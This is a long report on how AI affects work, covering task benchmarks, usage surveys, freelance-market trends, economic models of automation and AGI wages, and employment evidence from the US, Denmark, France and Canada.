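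Both tests also give the AI unusually clear instructions. Each GDPval task comes with all the information needed to do it, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance drops when they remove some of it. In an ordinary office, finding out what the client wants is often a large part of the job. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean that AI had fully automated these professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

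### What people use it for

AI use at work is common but still mostly occasional. In August 2026, according to Gallup, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put the figures at 45%, 23% and 10% a year earlier, and found much more use in technology and professional services than in frontline jobs. Gallup also finds that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in how much they collaborate. This fits the tests, which show AI doing well on documents but don't measure collaboration.

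Coding is the largest category of use in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It made up 35% of use on Claude.ai in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of use, down from 24% three months earlier, so people were using Claude for a wider range of tasks. These figures cover only Claude, and Anthropic sells a popular coding tool, so they don't measure the share of all coding that AI does.

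The index also separates automation from augmentation. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, 77% of business use through its API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The API lets a company's own software send work to the model, often with nobody there to discuss a draft, so the difference may reflect how people reach the model as much as the tasks themselves. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that augmentation had increased slightly on both the API and Claude.ai. If AI were steadily moving from helping people to replacing them, augmentation would be expected to fall, although a few months is a short period.

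People may use AI for tasks it doesn't do well. Anthropic's January 2026 report recalculated exposure by giving more weight to tasks at which Claude usually succeeds and to those that matter most in the job. On this measure, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry clerks and database architects. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer, a pattern that did not appear in the Remote Labor Index. The findings are compatible because much of Claude's use is coding, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI.

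Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) added a survey of Claude users. About half of the roughly 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. The share among all workers is probably much lower, since many don't use Claude. But the respondents know their own jobs, which is an advantage over the annotators of 2023.

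Microsoft's study of its Copilot chatbot covers more ordinary use. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) matched about 100,000 conversations that Americans had with the free version between January and September 2024 to the work activities that make up each occupation. A second sample, of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, showed which activities went well. Sales was among the occupational groups where AI was most applicable, along with computing and office support, because much of selling is giving people information.

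This is a problem for the three-role claim. A shopper who asks a chatbot to compare two washing machines is getting help that a shop assistant used to provide, and the shop's staff may never know. Defenders of the claim tend to picture a salesperson using AI to prepare for a meeting, rather than a customer using it in place of a salesperson. The Copilot data are from 2024, and chatbots have since become much better at researching products.

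### Which skills clients ask for

If AI is taking over some skills, employers should be advertising for them less. Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for early signs, because a client who starts using AI can stop posting projects without laying anyone off.

The simplest freelance work has shrunk the most. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in October 2026 that Upwork, the largest freelance marketplace, had told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. According to the data company Vollna, postings fell in 11 of 12 major categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. The share of projects open to beginners fell from almost 15% in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of these projects fell by 29%, compared with 19% for the whole market.

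Technical skill with AI is in demand, but it may not stay scarce for long. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while the average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found, however, that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours, and that clients combine tasks in new ways. Both companies benefit from good news about AI work. The findings can both be true because income per contract fell in one fast-growing category of creative work, while the study covers many kinds of projects.

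People who can direct AI and take charge of a result also seem to be in demand. Clients ask for expert-level experience in nearly half of Upwork's AI-related IT projects. Huxiu describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to double the number of clients they served and raised their hourly rate by 20%. But expert projects can become a larger share of postings without any rise in demand for experts if easier projects disappear.

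Hiring decisions give some reason to doubt that expertise is becoming more valuable in general. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports their finding that demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became about 8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate they asked for became more useful. Clients seem to care less who does the work when AI can bring most candidates up to an acceptable standard.

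Upwork data is less informative about social skills. Most Upwork contracts are short and remote, so few involve a salesperson looking after the same customer for years. The data can't show whether employers now place more value on the ability to maintain such relationships.

### Building, selling and answering for results

Building software is among the most exposed kinds of work in the 2023 grades and is the most common use of Claude, but engineers may still have to check the results. The AI judge's failure supports this, at least for visual work. But adding an AI critic improved the agents' projects, so people's advantage at checking may be temporary.

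The tests cover sales paperwork but not conversations with customers. AI can prepare the medical equipment quote in GDPval, but the task doesn't include persuading the hospital to accept it. High scores on such tasks therefore don't refute the claim that customers prefer to buy from a person. The low exposure rating for face-to-face selling doesn't support that claim either, because the rating is based on the assumption that the claim is true.

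None of these measures covers who should be responsible for the result. An expert can judge an AI's insurance report to be better than a colleague's without considering who would pay if it were wrong. The measures therefore neither support nor weaken the argument that owners would remain.

None of them counts jobs, either. Suppose engineers spend half their working time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The same work now needs 25% fewer hours. The employer could cut a quarter of its engineers, keep them all and build a third more software, or hire more engineers because cheaper software brings in new customers. The exposure score would be 50% in all three cases.

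## When does automating tasks end an occupation?

An occupation ends when AI takes over all of its tasks. If AI takes over most of them, the occupation can still employ more people than before. Employment then depends mainly on how much more customers buy when the price falls, and on whether firms can separate the tasks AI does from the ones it doesn't. If AI becomes able to do every task in the economy, people may still have paid work, as long as computing power stays scarce or some of the work still needs a person.

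### Displacement, demand and new tasks

Most economists who study automation start from a task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. In this model, firms make a product by combining tasks, and give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it have to find other tasks, and this displacement lowers demand for labour. But the product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend their savings on something else. Both raise demand for the tasks that people still do. The technology may also create new tasks.

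Suppose an accounting firm buys software that reconciles ledgers. Its clerks have less to do. The firm lowers its prices, and some shopkeepers who used to do their own books become clients. Someone also has to investigate the transactions the software flags, which is a new task. The task model doesn't predict which of these effects will be largest.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build on this model but doubt that seemingly new tasks are really new. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, is a new task in a job description. But it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If AI can do each of these things, it can do the new task too. So a new task protects workers only while it includes something AI can't do, however many new occupations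 earlier technologies created.

### Employment when AI does part of the work

The effect of automation on jobs depends heavily on demand for the product, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the hours that go into a product, at negligible cost. Each unit then needs (1 − *s*) times as much labour as before. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price falls by the same proportion.

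Demand elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If it is the same at every price, customers now buy (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) times as much. Multiplying labour per unit by the number of units gives employment as a multiple of its old level:

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

| Share of hours AI does | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 | *e* starts at 1.5 and falls |
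| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line because all of the customers' money goes on wages in this example, so at a given wage, employment can grow only if customers spend more on the product in total. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the extreme case of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can suddenly make ten (*s* = 0.9) and customers want no more calculators than before (*e* = 0), nine workers lose their jobs.

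The calculation overstates employment in one respect. It assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed, but in most industries labour is only part of the cost. If wages make up 60% of the price and AI does half the work, the price falls by 30%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls to 85% of its old level, whereas the simple formula has it rising to 141%. The elasticity would have to be about 1.9 to keep employment from falling.

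Elasticity is also likely to fall as a product gets cheaper. For example, people don't file a second tax return because the price has dropped. The last column of the table uses a straight-line demand curve, with 40 customers at $60 and one more for each dollar off the price, up to 100. The elasticity starts at 1.5 and falls to 0.43 once the price has halved. Employment rises by about 4% at first, then falls, and is 12% below its starting level by the time AI does half the work. Studies that find elastic demand at today's prices may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after a large price cut.

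Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, notes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that farming employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food.

### The last task

In the column for *e* = 1.5, an occupation that is 99% automated employs ten times as many people as it used to, and one that is 99.9% automated would employ about 32 times as many. At 100% it employs nobody, because no unit needs any labour, however many customers buy. (The formula breaks down here because it puts the price at zero. In practice AI costs something to run, so the price stays above zero and the quantity stays finite.) Employment could therefore keep rising until the occupation is fully automated.

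Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than the ones before it. Imas, who wrote the essay with Soumitra Shukla, imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, the employer still has to pay someone to do them, but if it is the only task left, automating it saves the whole salary.

Exposure scores therefore understate the risk to jobs with few tasks. Imas considers long-distance truck drivers and warehouse workers the most overlooked examples. Other people usually load the truck and plan the route, so the driver mostly drives, and companies such as Aurora Innovation already run driverless trucks commercially on some routes. A management consultant has a much higher exposure score but does research, designs presentations, coordinates a team and wins over the client's staff, so most of the work remains when AI produces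 a first draft of the slides.

The argument depends on how finely one divides a job into tasks. A truck driver also secures loads, deals with breakdowns and talks to customs officers, and someone would have to do these things for a driverless truck. Automating the driving is more likely to end the occupation if a few people at a depot can do the remaining tasks for a hundred trucks than if someone has to travel with each truck.

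### One weak step spoils the product

The discussion so far has treated the remaining tasks only as hours of work that AI hasn't removed. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that these tasks may themselves change when the others disappear. One reason is that people do the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory to AI. The theory is about products that take many steps, all of which have to go well. The value of such a product depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together, so one bad step ruins the product even if the others go well. Kremer named the theory after the O-ring, a seal, because a single faulty one destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

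Suppose a worker splits a 40-hour week equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If ten hours gives a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, then output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over one task and does it at quality *q*, the worker has 13.3 hours for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output becomes *q* × 1.33³, or 2.37*q*.

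If AI takes over one of the worker's four tasks and does it as well as the worker did, output more than doubles. Even if the AI is half as good, output rises by 19%, because the worker's extra attention to the other tasks more than offsets the AI's lower quality. But if AI takes over three of the four tasks at half the worker's quality, output falls by half. Whether automating one task is profitable depends on which others the firm has automated, and a firm may do best to wait and automate several at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

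This "focus effect" can raise wages, but its size in the example depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A nurse with twice as long to change a dressing won't do it twice as well. Even if output per worker rises, the number of jobs still depends on demand.

### Weak and strong bundles

The O-ring argument assumes that the worker keeps the remaining tasks. A firm might instead split the job, giving part to AI and hiring someone cheaper for the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) study when that happens in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone while a person does the other.

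A job is a weak bundle of tasks when splitting it costs little. AI then takes over one of the two tasks, the job narrows, and employment falls if demand is inelastic enough. When splitting the job is expensive, the bundle is strong, and the worker does both tasks with help from AI, still sells the complete service, and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

In his newsletter, Silicon Continent, Garicano gives three reasons why splitting a job might be expensive. One is that nobody can tell in advance which task a customer will need. Wu studied a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to notice what customers weren't saying and to prevent exchanges that might end up on social media. A manager there said that separating these cases from the routine ones would mean switching between AI and people too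 often.

Another is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Finally, when several contributors produce something together, it can be hard to tell whose fault a mistake was. But if an accountant signs an audit that AI drafted, banks and regulators know whom to blame.

Accountants and bookkeeping clerks both spend much of their time on spreadsheets, and Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper gave both a probability of automation above 90%. The BLS now expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow 5% by 2034 and the number of clerks to fall 6%. Garicano argues that the occupations differ because recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, while an accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk.

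Travel agents booked flights and planned complicated trips. Customers could easily book flights without an agent, so employment is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who stayed charge for planning complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The occupation survived, but someone who became a travel agent in 1999 probably needed to find another job.

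Wages are harder to predict. Garicano and colleagues find that splitting jobs raises productivity most but can push wages down, because everyone who did the automated task moves into the remaining work. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes a comparison of accounting clerks and inventory clerks by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Computers took over the same sort of routine checking and arithmetic from both groups, but accounting clerks' wages rose while inventory clerks' wages fell. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) models a job's wage as following its most expert task, so the effect on pay depends on whether the machine removes the hard part of the job or the dull part. Pay can therefore rise in a shrinking occupation, as it did for accounting clerks.

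### Do messy jobs last longest?

In *Messy Jobs* (2026), a book based on their theory, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that a job's difficulty does little to protect it from automation. Chess is very hard for people, but computers mastered it early. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, reports that Garicano defines a clean job as a single task that people do repeatedly and whose results are easy to verify, which makes it ideal for training a machine. Truck driving comes close to this. In a messy job, the remaining tasks can't be done properly if one is taken away.

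In *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), Garicano argues that the messier a job is, the more capable AI has to be before it can go from augmenting workers to automating the job. He expects only a few per cent of jobs to be clean and most careers to be in a "messy middle", where people combine thinking with social and physical work.

Some evidence supports the theory. Garicano and Paul Heaton found that American police departments that only installed crime-mapping computers in the 1990s and 2000s solved no more crimes. Departments improved only if they also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible. This is good evidence that organisations are slow to benefit from technology, but weaker evidence that jobs are safe, since some departments did reorganise and a firm that has reorganised once can do it again.

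A more serious weakness is that it is easy to decide, after an occupation has survived, that its bundle of tasks must have been strong. Garicano himself says there is little good research on which bundles will last, so the theory is also not yet much use for forecasting.

The cost of splitting a job also changes. Gans's model predicts that automation splits a job when the machine has standard interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it and take work back without knowing the context. AI companies are working hard to build such interfaces. Garicano considers this splitting a bigger threat to workers than automation itself, because it could leave only "shells of jobs" that many people can do.

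A strong bundle protects a worker only if AI can't do all the tasks in it. If a system could talk to the patient, read the records and interpret the scan, the hospital wouldn't need to split the radiologist's job. It could give the system all three tasks, and the benefit of doing them together would then favour AI. The radiologist would be left mainly with legal responsibility.

In Gans's model, even a strong bundle of tasks can preserve the senior job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, a law firm partner who once sent research to a junior can now do it with AI.

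### Are engineering, selling and owning strong bundles?

Some engineering is very messy. In Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), Garicano describes the head of engineering at a manufacturing plant, who decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, then negotiates with workers and senior management to get it done. Much of what she needs to know is specific to the plant and isn't in any textbook. But a programmer who receives a precise specification and writes code that either passes its tests or fails has a nearly clean job. The engineers who told Noah Smith that coding was always incidental to their work were in effect saying that their bundle is strong, which is probably true for those who decide what to build.

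Sales jobs vary just as much. Garicano's favourite example of a messy job is a bank manager who looks after small-business clients. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager has to know the results well enough to use them in the meeting, so a separate person or machine can't easily take over the research. Travel agents who mainly booked flights were also salespeople, but customers found they could do without them.

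Running a business can be a bundle of either kind, but owning shares can't, because it involves no tasks. Garicano argues for keeping people at the top of firms because some decisions aren't covered by any contract. For example, if an electrician and a plumber both need the same wall on the same day, somebody has to decide who waits. That person needs information that others will share only with someone they trust, and must be there to take the blame. A firm can dismiss a chief executive after a failed product launch to show that it has changed course, but Garicano thinks dismissing an AI agent wouldn't have this effect.

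This argument supports keeping managers, whether or not they own anything. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, lists entrepreneurs, senior managers and people who put new technology into practice in the book's highest tier. Garicano also accepts that AI could in principle hold such authority, but it would need equivalents of company registries, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony. Those took people centuries to build, though legislators could presumably move faster for AI if they wanted to.

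The bundle theory is therefore a poor basis for the three-role claim. It implies that some engineers and salespeople are protected and others are exposed, and the jobs in its messy middle include nurses, shop managers and factory managers.

### If AI can do every task

Bundles and bottlenecks help workers only while AI can't do some of the work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy after that point, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work given enough computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, as well as therapy and nursing, where he argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

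Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, doing science and delivering goods, while he suggests that hospitality, crafts, design and judging court cases may be supplementary. He shows that AI ends up doing all of the bottleneck work, although people may work alongside it, and that some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

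Wages depend on what it would cost to use compute instead. Suppose it takes two units of compute to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each unit could otherwise produce something worth $10. An employer will pay the bookkeeper up to $20 an hour, because hiring the bookkeeper frees compute worth $20. At $25, the employer would use AI. People who do supplementary work by themselves earn less than this limit, because if they earned more, it would be worth automating their work.

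The bookkeeper's wage stays at about $20 however rich the economy gets. If compute increases a hundredfold, output eventually does too, but replacing the bookkeeper still takes the same amount of compute. The share of national income that goes to workers (the labour share) therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute.

Restrepo estimates that eight billion human brains could perform up to about 10^28 operations a second. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54, in which case workers would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income. But he puts current computing capacity at only 10^21, thousands of times less than even his lowest estimate for all human brains, so the labour share might take a long time to collapse. It would collapse sooner if computers can do the same jobs with much less compute than a brain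 uses, as they already do for arithmetic.

### Why comparative advantage gives limited protection

Economists often reply to fears about AGI with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still trade, because the neighbour gains by concentrating on what it does best. In the same way, people could still do bookkeeping even if AI did it better, because computers used for bookkeeping would be unavailable for more valuable work, such as designing drugs.

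This is true in Restrepo's model, and it is why the bookkeeper still gets $20. But the principle doesn't mean that any essential work will be left to people. Suppose only people delivered goods while AI did everything else. Output of everything else would keep growing while deliveries did not, so each delivery would become more valuable until it was worth using compute for it. The principle doesn't guarantee high wages either, because it implies only that people will have something to sell, and the price might be low.

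Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. He reasons that some of them could always set up an AGI-free zone and produce what they used to. If the rest of the economy has better uses for them, it must pay them at least what they could earn there. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land, energy or anything else in limited supply. It also covers only workers' total earnings, so individual workers can still earn less.

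"Before AGI" is also a low standard, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise above their no-automation level as machines make workers more productive, then fall back to it as automation nears completion. Workers who end up no worse off than before any automation are therefore still much worse off than they were at the peak.

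Wages can begin to fall well before AI does everything. In one of the paper's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%, even though people are still essential for the rest. People whom AI displaces from a single occupation can move to other work, but when AI displaces people from most tasks in the economy at once, they all compete for the few tasks that remain, and labour stops being scarce.

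What happens over time depends on a race. Automation pushes more people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines and buildings makes labour scarcer again. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What AI automates | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise by roughly 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
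| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail that stays with people | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Because wages can recover, as they do in the last scenario, an early fall in wages after a burst of AI automation wouldn't prove that human work was ending. Rising wages wouldn't prove that it was safe, either.

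Other changes to the model also change the results substantially. If a tenth of output depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI speeds up research enough, wages can rise again after a collapse. If society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages could keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

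### Scarce computing power and the need for a person

Restrepo's bookkeeper earns a wage only because compute always has another valuable use. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens if it doesn't. In his model, there may or may not be enough compute to attempt every problem worth solving.

If there are more problems than compute can handle, people keep their wages because their work saves compute, much as in Restrepo's model. If there is more compute than problems, some computers sit idle. An idle computer can do the bookkeeping without taking compute away from work such as drug design, so comparative advantage no longer helps the bookkeeper. Everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work. The few who know more handle the cases it can't solve, and most income goes to people who own the rights to the problems.

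That outcome also requires AI to work without human involvement. If each problem still needs a person at some point to use judgement, take responsibility or do something physical, people are the scarce resource and all income goes to labour. Pay becomes more equal, because expertise adds less when everyone has an excellent free assistant.

| Is compute scarce? | Does each problem need a person? | Who has work | Who gets the income |
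| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Everyone | Workers and owners of compute |
| No | No | People who know more than the AI | Mostly owners of the problems |
| No | Yes | Everyone | Workers |

So if compute were free, labour's share of income could fall almost to zero or rise to 100%, depending on whether the work needs a person. Legislators have some control over this, since they can require a human signature.

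Garicano thinks the supply of problems could also grow. Somebody has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose a solution is worth $100 and AI succeeds 80% of the time, so an attempt is worth $80. If defining a task costs $30, entrepreneurs will keep finding new tasks until compute is scarce again and earns $50 per attempt. If defining a task costs more than $80, they stop. He thinks people become redundant only if AI works alone, compute exceeds the available problems, and new problems cost too much to define.

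He treats the cost of specifying a task as given, but AI is getting better at specifying tasks and checking results. If that cost fell, compute would stay scarce, which would support wages, but the engineers and managers who now specify tasks would lose work.

Engineers have no special status in any of these models once AI can do everything. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include science, maintaining infrastructure and making decisions, which are close to what engineers and managers do. In his model, AI is certain to take on this bottleneck work. He thinks some other work, including hospitality and live performance, might stay entirely with people. Owners of compute do very well, but their income comes from their property rather than a job.

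## Has employment fallen where AI can do the work?

In the United States, employment has fallen among workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers there have done about as well as older workers in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Young people in France and Canada also seem to have more trouble getting hired, though in Canada this includes jobs that AI can hardly do. Danish records show no effect on earnings or hours. None of these studies finds a large fall in total employment.

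### The American payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, using the grades GPT-4 gave for a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, and divides them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, receptionists and software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides.

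They then compared workers of the same age across occupations. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have about 89 young workers for every 100 they started with, about 19% fewer than the 110 they would have if they had grown as fast as the others.

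The 19% is therefore a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of jobs that disappeared. A graduate who trains as an electrician instead of becoming an accounts clerk widens that gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the comparison group.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Across all ages, it grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole sample.

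The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether the mix of occupations in the US economy is changing unusually fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its 2025 analysis among the studies that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. That finding is compatible with a fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, because they are a small share of all workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in that group removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would hardly show in a measure of the whole economy.

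Firms shrank this group by hiring fewer people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Base pay followed a similar trend in both, although the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in these occupations.

### Why the headline number rose from 13% to 19%

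In the first version of their paper, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline in employment of 13%. They reported 16% in the November 2025 version and 19% in August 2026. Part of the latest increase comes from a change of method, so it overstates how quickly employment worsened.

The earlier figures compared jobs within the same firm. If a bank loses money and stops hiring, a comparison across the whole economy could wrongly attribute the freeze to AI, because banks employ many people in exposed occupations. Comparing the change in the number of young accountants at the bank with the change in the number of young cleaners there removes the effect of anything that affects all of its jobs equally in a given month. The 19% figure compares occupations without this adjustment. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four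 percentage points in less than a year.

The within-firm results have become less certain. With improved matching of job titles to occupations and the loosest rules for which firms to include, the relative decline for 22- to 25-year-olds is about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% in the next fifth. Under the stricter rules of the August 2025 version, the decline is still about 12% in the second group but only about 5% in the most exposed, which is less than half the original estimate and too small to distinguish from zero. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the most exposed occupations to show the largest decline, though the exposure grades may be too rough to separate the top two groups reliably.

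The ADP sample also doesn't fully represent the country. It includes few firms with fewer than ten workers, and it omits firms that opened or closed because it follows a fixed set. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with a large government survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, within the survey's margin of error.

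The two sources agree closely for professional services, information and finance, where the gaps are 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than unexposed ones, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers. The payroll result is therefore fairly well supported for office-based industries, but the evidence doesn't justify applying the 19% to all young Americans.

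### Denmark, France and Canada

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study, recorded who uses AI, which the American payroll records don't show. In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and for those that didn't.

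The newest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), finds no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release and rules out effects larger than 2%. The result also holds for early-career jobs and heavy chatbot users. AI did change the work itself, as employers created tasks such as checking AI output and connecting AI to existing systems. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

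Comparing users with non-users in the same country helps exclude interest rates and other conditions that affect both groups. But it can miss effects of AI that both groups share, for example if competition from AI-using firms led other firms to hire less too. The results also stop about two years after ChatGPT's release, before most of today's agents existed. Timing can't fully explain the disagreement with the American study, though, because the gap in the ADP records was already large in 2024.

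In France, young people's entry into work seems to be slowing, according to the finance ministry report *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026). The report lists this among the trends that could be linked to AI, but a slowdown for young people in general would be weak evidence of a link unless it were worse in occupations more exposed to AI.

Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), economists at the French statistics office INSEE, find that employment in computer programming has begun to fall over the past two years in both France and the United States, mainly among young entrants. Meanwhile, the industry's value added (what it produces minus what it buys from other firms) has been rising. This pattern fits AI better than weaker demand for software, which would be expected to reduce output too. However, firms that hired too many people during the pandemic could also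 cut staff without producing less.

The link to AI is weaker in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, tracked employment from November 2022 to December 2025. Employment generally grew regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, but more slowly for younger and less educated workers. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring also fell in occupations with little exposure. If AI were the main cause, hiring in those occupations should have held steady.

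Other Canadian data suggest that AI might still add to the problem. The Bank of Canada finds that the time unemployed people take to find work has risen in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while rates of losing or leaving a job have stayed similar. But it measures the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so some of the increase may predate it. Business Data Lab (2026) reports that youth employment has recently lagged in professional services and finance, which use a lot of AI, but the patterns are very different in other industries that do.

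### Could something else explain the gap?

Generative AI's effect on employment is hard to isolate because other changes happened around the same time. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change had just made software development more expensive. Any of these could have reduced hiring in occupations exposed to AI.

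Brynjolfsson and colleagues test such explanations by comparing occupations that differ in exposure to AI but are alike in some other respect, such as how strongly they respond to interest rates. If interest rates caused the gap, it should shrink in this comparison. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, in percentage points |
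| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| Interest rates, remote job advertisements and degrees together | −8 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

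In the sample of firms followed since 2021, the gap is 19 points with all firms, 19 without computer occupations, and 17 without technology firms. This counts against over-hiring by technology firms as the cause, since the gap should then mostly disappear without them. It also counts against the explanation based on a US tax change. From 2022, firms could no longer deduct all their research and software development costs in the year they paid them, which mainly affected firms that employ many developers.

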